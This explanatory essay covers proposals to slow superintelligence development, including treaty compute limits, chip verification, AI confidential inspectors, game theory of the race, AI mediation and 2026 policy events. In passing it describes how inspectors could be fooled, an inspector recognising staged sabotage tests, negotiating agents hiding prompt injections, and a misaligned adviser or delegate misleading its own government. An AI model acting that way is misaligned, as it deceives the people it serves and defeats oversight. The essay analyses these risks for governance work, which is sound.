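*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which wants such a halt, and they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

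### What inspectors would have to check

The treaty limits the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a new model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the limit is below what companies had already reached. The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be little use for a forbidden run.

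Large data centers are the easiest to find because they use so much electricity. Scher (2025) pointed out in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate centers with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about centers with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips should be easier to track, because only about three factories seem to make the main processors.

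Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while running a finished model requires much less. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, so that the chips could run existing models but would be very inefficient at training a new one. They could also rerun a random sample of the owner's declared work. As an invented example, suppose an owner would have to falsify 100 entries in the records to hide a forbidden run. If inspectors reran 3 percent of all entries, they would have about a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the false ones.

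Checking how people use existing models is harder, because the same model on the same chips can answer customers' questions or do forbidden AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could treat this as a smaller problem, since existing models didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much. A year later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. A treaty signed now would have to require monitoring of what people ask models to do.

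Research on algorithms may be the hardest activity to check, and it could undo the other limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. A developer could then train it in a week on a cluster that the treaty doesn't monitor.

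The experiments behind this progress can also be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half the algorithmic advances used in two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty would let anyone keep twice that much computing power without monitoring.

### Where AI labor could help

AI systems could help invent verification technology and make it harder to defeat. Ideally, chips would report reliably on their own use, but a state that owns the chips can take them apart and tamper with them. Scher and colleagues rely on an outside estimate that developing chips that could resist a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years. AI agents might shorten that time by searching designs for weaknesses, and people could confirm a weakness by exploiting it. Factories would still have to make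 the new chips or modify the old ones.

So far there is little sign that AI is doing much of the inventing. For the 2026 paper, Scher used language models mainly for formatting and checking for typos, and occasionally for brainstorming.

Current systems seem better suited to searching through large amounts of monitoring data. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, collects more than a million pieces of encrypted data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. An AI treaty would add chip records, power readings and computer code to the material inspectors have to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes that AI systems used to develop algorithms keep activity logs for a trusted verifier.

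Scher thinks automated methods would be the best way to monitor organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Many AI companies already use software to look for forbidden uses of their models. It should be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software checks everything.

AI systems could also act as confidential inspectors that read secret material and report only whether the owner had kept the rules. People can erase an AI system's memory after the inspection, which they can't do with a human inspector who has read a rival's training code.

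### How a confidential inspector would work

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a basic way to use AI for verification. Two organizations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor examines one side's data, asks for anything important that seems to be missing, and writes a report for both sides. Its operators then delete the data.

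*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) argues that a capable model could serve as a trusted third party if everyone agreed on the model, its instructions, its inputs and its permitted outputs. But if China built a model to verify an agreement, the United States would worry that it had been trained to overlook Chinese violations, and China would have the same worry about an American model. Both could study a model whose weights, or parameters, were public, but nobody can yet read weights well enough to rule out a hidden flaw. Alternatively, each side could build its own model, and a flag from either would lead to further checks, so neither side could hide its violations just by corrupting its own model.

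Both sides also have to confirm which model is running. Secure hardware can do this through a process called remote attestation:

1. The side that wants to check sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that only the hardware can use.
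4. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number shows that the owner isn't replaying an old answer.

Attestation can show that the approved model is running, but not that the two sides were right to approve it. It also requires trusting the company that made the chip. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) assumes that everyone trusts the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia. Two hospitals might accept that, but China would have good reason not to let its security depend on a secret key in an American chip.

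*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing a way to collect evidence of how a cluster is used without either side having to trust the other's processors. Someone would still have to work out from that evidence whether the owner had broken the rules. Shumailov and colleagues imagine physical safeguards for the inspector's own hardware. The two sides could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, use memory that they can reliably erase, and put the machine in an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

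The inspector then needs enough information to answer the question. For a medium-sized training run, Scher and colleagues' treaty would require all the code and data, and an estimate of the total number of calculations. The inspector could read these inside the owner's building. But a model that has only the files the owner provides may not detect that others are missing, so it would also need outside evidence, such as the number of chips on the site and how much power they used.

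An AI inspector can leak less if it is allowed to write less. Suppose it must choose one of four answers: the owner complied, the owner broke the rules, there was too little data, or someone tried to deceive it. Each answer carries at most 2 bits of information, so 1,000 inspections would reveal at most 2,000 bits, about as much as 250 letters of plain text. The two sides would also have to agree on the questions in advance, because a rival that could choose its own would need only 20 yes-or-no answers to pick out one possibility from a million.

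However, such a short answer is hard to dispute. For a related kind of monitoring, Forethought suggests letting an accused institution give the AI system more data to rebut a finding. People might also want to repeat the inspection with a different model, but they can't if the operators have deleted the data. The owner could instead keep a sealed copy and give the other side its digital fingerprint beforehand, so that nobody could secretly change the files. If the two sides still disagreed, human inspectors might have to look at the evidence, which could expose some secrets.

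### What to do with 58 flags

An inspector can be right about most sites and still be wrong about most of the violations it reports. Suppose it carries out 1,000 inspections, of which 1 percent involve violations. It catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites:

violations caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The inspector raises about 58 flags, and about 9 are correct, so a flagged site has only about a 15 percent chance of having broken the rules. Imposing sanctions on that basis would be reckless, and publishing every flag would result in about 50 false accusations. A flag should instead lead to a confidential second check.

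The table shows what happens if the second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently.

| | Sites flagged | Real violations among them | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the AI inspector | 58.5 | 9 | 1 |
| After the second check | 10.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

A site flagged twice has about a 77 percent chance of having broken the rules, which justifies a serious investigation but isn't proof. Since another copy of the same model might repeat the first one's mistakes, the second check should use different kinds of evidence, such as interviews with staff, a visit to the site or a rerun of the disputed work. People could manage this for 58 sites, since inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty.

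They would also have to look for violations that the AI inspector missed. One violation remains among the roughly 941 sites the AI did not flag, and a random check of 50 of them would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. Repeated AI inspections would help if each had an independent chance of catching the violation, but a disguise that got past the first inspection would probably get past later ones too.

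If each side built its own inspector, and either inspector could raise a flag, the two would together catch nearly all ten violations, assuming their errors were independent. But they would raise about 106 flags, about 97 of them false. The sides would not have to trust a single model, but they would have to do nearly twice as many second checks.

### How a state could fool or exclude the inspector

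These figures assume that violators don't prepare for this particular AI inspector. Shumailov and colleagues point out that if its weights were public, a state could practice against its own copy as often as it liked. If each disguise had a 1 percent chance of fooling the model, a state that tried 500 different disguises would almost certainly find one that worked. A secret model would be harder to practice against, but also harder for both sides to examine and confirm.

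The best way to guard against falsified records is to compare the owner's files with evidence that the owner can't easily edit. To go undetected, a false record of a cluster's work would have to match the cluster's power use, network traffic and the results of any reruns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses analog sensors on chips that could help account for computing power, and extra tests to detect faked results.

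Forethought would also like people to build AI systems that can tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, and to measure how often the systems succeed. This would be useful, but an AI inspector with that skill might also recognize the staged violations people use to check whether it is sabotaging its work.

States may also refuse to give a foreign model access to the weights of their own best models, since anyone who copied the weights would have those models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. Their treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Some checks, such as power readings and limits on the connections between chips, wouldn't require anyone to see the weights.

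The treaty also gives owners a strong reason to cooperate, because they would have to turn off any AI hardware that inspectors couldn't adequately check. But governments would have to accept that rule first, and technical research can't show whether they would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware methods for enforcing AI agreements, assesses only whether the methods are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which may be a bigger obstacle to a confidential inspector than the engineering.

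### Research that leaves few traces

Even a very good inspector can't read files in a data center they don't know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge in enforcing limits on AI research. People could use them to test new ideas, or to run AI systems that come up with ideas and write the code.

A secret project would still have trouble using its discoveries on a large scale. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in bigger ones, so researchers eventually need more computing power to test which ones are worth pursuing. AI inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods, so the project might be unable to use a better algorithm in any of the largest data centers. This would slow it down considerably, though less so if its algorithms became efficient enough for small clusters.

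The people involved may also be easier to find than their ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview them, monitor where they work, and offer asylum and money to whistleblowers. Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects, so people would still do much of the detection. Legal penalties should also discourage most researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

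These methods will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project currently needs both experts and chips, but with a sufficiently capable model it might need only the chips. There would then be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people, but this helps only where inspectors know about the systems. AI labor could therefore make open research easier to check but also make secret research easier to carry out. This is a good reason to agree on a treaty before AI can do the research alone.

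### What exists so far

Some of the simpler methods are already in use in other fields. The US government has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and chemical weapons inspectors have the right to interview staff. The chemical weapons treaty also lets members request a short-notice inspection of any facility, although no country has ever done so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. AI tools already check code for bugs and security flaws, but finding forbidden research that someone has hidden is a different task.

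The underlying technology for a confidential inspector exists as a prototype. Duddu and He ran language models in secure hardware on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists had in common, and searching a private database. Another component checked the answers and reworded any that revealed sensitive information. The models did almost as well as ordinary ones on these tasks, scored less than 6 percentage points lower on others, and leaked very little.

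Purely cryptographic methods would require less trust in the hardware, but according to Duddu and He, these methods take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Even at 100 seconds per token, a 500-token report would take about 14 hours.

These tests were very different from an inspection between rival states. Duddu and He didn't test their system on arms control, and their design doesn't protect against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. A state with the inspector's hardware in its building would be well placed to try one.

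Verification methods built into AI chips are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Scher and colleagues' treaty and the joint US-Chinese AI inspector are still only proposals. If governments adopted the treaty today, they would at first have to rely on human inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips.

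## Using AI to help rivals agree to slow down

Rival governments must decide they want an agreement and settle its terms before inspectors can check compliance with it. AI labor might help with both steps, but how much it could help depends partly on why the rivals are racing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. If the AI race works like this, a country would rush ahead even if it were sure its rival would slow down, and only an outside mechanism, such as an enforceable treaty, could change its choice.

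Carlsmith thinks this picture may make the problem look harder than it is. Drawing mainly on earlier work by Katja Grace, he argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should go after whichever animal they expect the other to hunt, so either outcome is stable once both expect it.

In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10 percent. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and, if people survive, leads to a world it prefers. But if the rival is going to slow down, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the country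 might reasonably decide that leading the world isn't worth that.

Carlsmith doesn't say how risky it would be if both countries rushed, or how much each surviving world is worth. Some invented values show how much trust an agreement might require. Let a world that the country leads be worth 1, a shared world 0.8, a world that its rival leads 0.5, and extinction 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the world that follows gives the country's four payoffs:

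| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival will slow down, the country should slow down when:

0.72*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.50*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 0.15/0.37, or about 41 percent. The country therefore doesn't need to be confident in its rival. A leader who had no idea what the rival would do, and put the chance at 50 percent, should slow down, while one who put it at 30 percent should rush.

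The rival has to make the same kind of guess, so Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a government that treats betrayal as inevitable gives the other side a reason to betray it. For the same reason, he thinks credible signs of willingness to slow down can make cooperation more likely.

### What better information could change

The most obvious way to help is verification, which gives each side better evidence that the other will slow down. But the 41 percent threshold also depends on the other numbers, and AI labor might change some of those, or at least what leaders believe about them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

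| Change to the example | How likely the rival must be to slow down before the country should |
|---|---|
| None | 41 percent |
| A better deal makes a shared world worth 0.9 | 33 percent |
| The country fears a rival-led world less and values it at 0.7 | 33 percent |
| Both rushing carries an 80 percent risk of extinction | The country should slow down whatever the rival does |
| Slowing down only reduces the risk to 40 percent | The country should rush whatever the rival does |

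Negotiators can try to make a shared world more valuable to both sides by finding terms that give each more of what it cares about, such as a larger share of the economic benefits of AI. Each side could then accept a higher risk that the other will cheat.

A country can also try to make rivals less afraid of what it would do if it won the AI race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if rivals see American AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. It suggests that the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A rival that believed this would have less to lose by slowing down. But such a promise is hard to make credible, because the country could break it once it had overwhelming power.

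The 80 percent figure comes from a possibility Carlsmith raises, in which both countries finish, either system could cause extinction, and their failures are independent. People would then have a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, chance of surviving both systems. The risk when both rush would therefore be 80 percent, rather than the 55 percent in the main example, where only the winner's AI matters. The payoff from joining the race would fall to 0.15, below the 0.20 from staying out, so a country that understood this would slow down without any agreement.

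The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is worth 0.48, better than the 0.35 from a race, but each country can get 0.50 by rushing alone. With these values, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when slowing down leaves an extinction risk above 37.5 percent. The case for an agreement therefore depends partly on how much alignment research people and AI systems could do in the extra time.

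All of this assumes that leaders take the danger seriously. If a leader thinks the extinction risk is zero in every case, rushing is worth 1 to them if the rival slows down and 0.75 if it doesn't, while slowing down is worth 0.8 and 0.5. This leader will always rush, and would value mutual restraint only slightly more than an open race. Even a small loss from delay would reverse that preference. Carlsmith thinks such beliefs could make the real situation worse than either game, because someone who doesn't believe in the danger may not want an agreement at all. Evidence about the risk might sway this leader if they trust whoever provides it, but evidence about the rival's intentions won't help much.

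### Facilitation and the Habermas Machine

Forethought describes a system that could help a group reach agreement by interviewing 3 to 300 people separately. It would map where they agree and disagree, do background research, and work out whose knowledge was most likely to change the group's understanding. It would then propose a joint statement or next step and revise it until it had broad support. Since the interviews could all happen at once, a process that now takes weeks of meetings might take much less time.

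Forethought considers this fairly feasible, partly because Google DeepMind researchers had already tested a version of it called the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the work, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another model predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as ranked ballots and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticized it, and the system wrote a revised version.

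For comparison, one participant in some groups wrote statements for the group. People preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, and the members' views often moved closer together during the process. But the margin was modest, and the human writers weren't professional mediators. The participants also had little reason to lie about their opinions and didn't have to give anything up afterwards, whereas governments negotiating over AI would have strong reasons to hide what they would accept.

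### Delegates and a neutral mediator

Forethought's design for automated negotiation addresses these hidden positions more directly. Each side would have an AI delegate that learned its preferences and asked for instructions on important choices. A neutral mediator, which might be another AI system, would talk to both sides in confidence, look for deals both would like, and send proposals back through the delegates. The governments would still decide whether to accept.

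For example, one country might accept a limit on training for up to 18 months, while the other wants it to last at least 12. Neither wants to reveal its position first, because the other could then demand more. The mediator could hear both positions, announce that a deal is possible, and propose 15 months without revealing what either side said.

But if the first country guesses that the mediator will split the difference, it can claim that 14 months is its limit and get a proposal of 13. If the second country also exaggerates and says it needs at least 16, the mediator will find no overlap and report that no deal exists. Forethought notes that, because of mathematical impossibility results, a designer cannot remove every incentive to lie without giving up many good deals. The designer can at best make lying rarely worthwhile, or make it hard for a country to tell when lying would help it.

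*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents tended to get better results, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some agents used tactics that would not work on a human, such as hiding prompt injections in their messages. The competition shows that AI systems can bargain with each other on a huge scale, but such tactics are a danger for diplomacy, because a government would be better off with no AI delegate than with one that a rival can trick into revealing the government's limits.

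Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. Nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably pursue what is best for the side it represents instead of telling that side what it wants to hear. Forethought therefore suggests starting with very minor disputes, such as what temperature to keep an office.

### Arbitration, drafting and advice

Agreements also fail because the parties disagree later about what they agreed to. For instance, a country might claim that a large training run only updates an existing model, while its rival says it creates a new one. Forethought proposes automated arbitration that would work roughly as follows:

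1. Before anyone signs, an AI system reads the agreement, points out unclear terms and checks that both sides accept its interpretation.
2. If a dispute arises, the system collects records and interviews each side.
3. It considers how the case looks from different points of view, such as legal precedent and each party's own position, and simulates a debate between them.
4. It gives a decision with detailed reasons, and might release money that the parties had set aside as a penalty.
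5. Either party can pay for a more thorough review, with human auditors or the courts as further options.

Forethought thinks current language models can do basic versions of most of this, but that their judgment may not be good enough for high-stakes cases. The models also lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, which a dispute over a secret data center would involve. A cautious way to start is to have an AI system judge the same case as a human arbitrator, with only the human's decision binding. Businesses could build a record of how often the two agreed. In a dispute between two powerful countries, there would also be no higher court to make the loser comply.

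AI systems could also help write the rules. Forethought imagines a tool that would read a draft charter or treaty, predict how the parties would try to exploit it, and suggest safer wording that kept the original purpose. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith hopes AI could help design better export controls and domestic regulation.

An AI agreement would need to specify carefully how development could resume. Carlsmith thinks an agreement shouldn't only forbid things, because a permanent ban would be hard to sustain and countries would be less willing to join if they couldn't see a way out. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability and let a project continue once it can show that the next step is safe. A national regulator could read a company's evidence and keep its secrets from competitors, but this would be much harder for an international body. If the United States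 had to submit its best algorithms to a body with Chinese staff, it would expect the algorithms to reach Beijing and perhaps speed up a secret project there.

Carlsmith sees no easy solution. If the countries shared their secrets freely, the leading country would give up much of its lead. They could agree to slow down without including a way to restart, but he considers that a serious flaw. A confidential AI inspector might help judge the evidence. AI drafters could compare many versions of the rules much faster than lawyers, but they couldn't make the leading country willing to accept any of them.

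Carlsmith also suggests that AI advisers could help leaders make wiser choices by the leaders' own standards. An adviser might show a president how the payoffs change under different assumptions, or point out that a rival's leader sees the same race very differently. Such advice would be most useful to a leader who was uncertain and willing to listen. The advisory role would also be an attractive target for a misaligned system, since advice to keep racing could sound reasonable.

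AI systems might help enforce an agreement by detecting violations or by shutting down forbidden projects with cyberattacks. Carlsmith raises the more unusual idea that countries could deliberately build approved data centers where their rivals could destroy them. If one side threw out the inspectors, the other could attack, so both would have less to gain from breaking the agreement. He recognizes that such threats increase the risk of war, including between great powers.

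### Why capable tools may not be enough

Carlsmith doubts that AI labor will help with restraint as much as it could help with alignment research. A company can assign a million AI agents to run experiments, but governments have to choose for themselves to slow down. He calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck, and he expects commercial and geopolitical pressure to limit what any tool can do.

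However, he thinks people may come to support measures that now seem unrealistic as they see more evidence of danger and AI affects their lives more directly. He cites an example from Yudkowsky and Soares: in the Second World War, the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. This shows that governments can make enormous efforts when they agree that they face a serious threat. It is weaker evidence that enemies can cooperate, since the Allies were working together to defeat an enemy.

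AI tools could matter most when rivals already want an agreement but can't find acceptable terms or don't trust each other to keep them. If one side mainly wants to win, better mediation won't change much. Forethought expects governments to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, which have clear commercial reasons to negotiate faster and more cheaply. The tools may become common in negotiating business contracts well before diplomats are ready to use them for a treaty.

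An agreement that succeeds in slowing AI development could still do harm. Carlsmith's greatest concern is that international restraint might concentrate power, for instance by moving all advanced AI development into one joint project or by relying on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules. He also worries that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian states. Even a government that fully accepts the danger of misaligned AI could reject some agreements for these reasons, and an honest adviser would have to mention them.

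These tools can also help people cooperate for bad purposes. Forethought lists price-fixing, organized crime and coup plots among the possible uses, and warns that AI companies could collude against the rest of society. A confidential mediator that helps two governments discuss a treaty could also help generals find out who would support a coup without any of them having to speak first.

Persuasion is another danger. Carlsmith suggests using AI to communicate the risks of misalignment, which could build support for restraint. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result shows that AI persuasion can change what people do with their own money, though getting someone to donate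 is very different from getting a government to give up a technological lead.

An AI's ability to persuade doesn't depend on whether its message is true. A government could use a persuasive system to warn the public about a real danger, and a company could use one to dismiss the same danger. In a negotiation, a persuasive mediator might produce an agreement that one side later regretted, and a delegate might talk its own government into accepting bad terms so that it could report success. The rate of agreement would therefore be a poor measure of how good a mediator is. Testers would also need to check whether both sides still supported the deal after independent advisers had explained it.

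### Forethought's reply

Forethought accepts that these harms are serious but argues that refusing to build coordination tools wouldn't prevent them, because the tools are useful enough that someone will almost certainly build them. People who start early can influence which versions appear, how seriously developers take the risks, and how soon the tools become widely available. Forethought also thinks that some form of better coordination may be close to necessary for handling advanced AI safely, and that the rest of society could use it to organize against people who misuse it.

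Forethought therefore favors speeding up only some of the tools. Transparent facilitation has little potential for misuse, because everyone can see how the system reached its proposal. A tool that finds weaknesses in rules could help someone plan a coup if only a few people had it, but could help everyone fix those weaknesses if many people had it. Forethought is more worried about confidential tools, and it isn't yet confident which designs are best.

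This is a reasonable way to choose early projects, but rival states would probably need the riskier tools. The United States and China won't discuss their military limits or show each other their best algorithms in public. Developers might reduce the danger by offering a confidential mediator only for negotiations that both governments have publicly announced, and by having inspectors from both sides examine its software. Because the mediator's existence and purpose would be public, it would be less useful to plotters, although a stolen copy could still serve them.

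### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This fits Carlsmith's view that the world should develop the ability to slow down even before it knows whether it will need to.

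In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the idea of a slowdown. President Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States couldn't let China take the lead.

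In a stag hunt, a small public commitment that a rival matches can help build trust. But neither company had to slow down to let evaluators in, so the exchange is only weak evidence that either would give up a lead.

Later that month, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

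The companies met officials again on December 3 and agreed that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By then they are also to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment in critical areas and stop the models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

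The reported terms improve oversight but don't limit how quickly companies can develop AI. If the government made the accord binding, it could at least spare a careful company from competing with rivals that ignored the rules. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements because a government can make competing companies slow down together, while no one has the same authority over competing countries.

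After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Ahead of the leaders' next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. He also expected the two countries to keep competing (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

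These plans could improve some of the estimates in the stag hunt. In Carlsmith's example, the country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If both countries think this, at least one is wrong, and shared tests might show which. Reports of serious incidents would also give both sides better evidence of the overall risk. IFP also wants the dialogue to prepare joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and ways to verify an agreement.

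Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the military agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. It also concerns military uses of AI, so both countries could keep to it while racing to build stronger systems.

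American officials have sent mixed signals about whether they would slow down. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI. Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese leaders would therefore have little reason to expect the United States to slow down. The restrictions might still make a later agreement easier for Washington to accept, because they limit how fast China could move if it broke its promises.

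Reports on the accord and the US-Chinese talks don't describe AI systems mediating, negotiating for either side or drafting terms. Officials may have used chatbots for routine research and writing, but that would be much less than Carlsmith and Forethought have in mind, so the efforts of 2026 were not a test of AI diplomacy.

The Shenzhen agreement could provide some suitable work for AI systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said that people still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong it. AI systems could draft hundreds of these scenarios from public information. Military experts from both countries could then discard the unrealistic ones and use the rest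 to decide what human involvement should require.

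## Will AI labor reach safety work in time?

Slowing down would help little if AI systems weren't ready to do safety work during the extra time, or if nobody assigned them to it. Carlsmith has three practical worries about this. AI may be able to automate capabilities research long before it can do much for safety. Once it can help with safety, there may be little time left. And companies may have capable systems and enough time, but use nearly all of their AI labor for something else.

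### Which research AI speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* roughly forecasts which kinds of AI research will become ten times faster first. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked. The ratings combine one person's judgments with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. On a scale of 1 to 10, where a higher score means AI should speed up the work more easily, capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

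The two groups' scores overlap. Testing models for dangerous abilities scores 5.93, higher than the 5.37 for improving the algorithms used in a model's initial training. Alignment theory, where progress depends on new insights and is very hard to verify, scores lowest at 4.04. Building the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks scores highest at 7.35.

The gap between the averages also depends heavily on the weight given to each factor. Capabilities researchers get much clearer feedback, but a shortage of computing power holds them back more often, and extra AI labor does less to relieve that. The forecast weights these two factors equally, and they nearly cancel out. Doubling the weight on computing power would narrow the gap, with averages of about 6.0 and 5.9. The forecast is therefore a reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first, but only weak evidence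 of how far ahead it will get.

### A 12-month step in 2.4 months

A difference in speed could determine whether safety work finishes in time. Suppose the safety work for the next generation of AI takes 100 researcher-years, and a company has 50 safety researchers. They would need 24 months without AI help, or 12 months if AI doubles their speed. The next step in capabilities would also have taken 12 months, so with that help they would finish just in time.

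But AI also makes capabilities research five times faster, so the next step takes only 2.4 months. By then the safety researchers have done a fifth of their work. The company must either wait another 9.6 months or find a way to make safety research ten times as fast as it was without AI:

months of delay needed = (24 / safety speedup) − 2.4

| Speedup of safety research | Time the safety work takes | Delay needed |
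|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 9.6 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 times | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | None |

Speeding up safety research fivefold, as much as capabilities research, isn't enough, because the safety work would have taken twice as long without any speedup. The company could instead hire 200 more safety researchers, if it could find them.

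The team may also fall short of the tenfold speedup if people have to do some of the work themselves. If a tenth of the work consists of judgments that the company won't leave to AI, those 10 researcher-years would take 50 people 2.4 months. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the team would only just finish in time.

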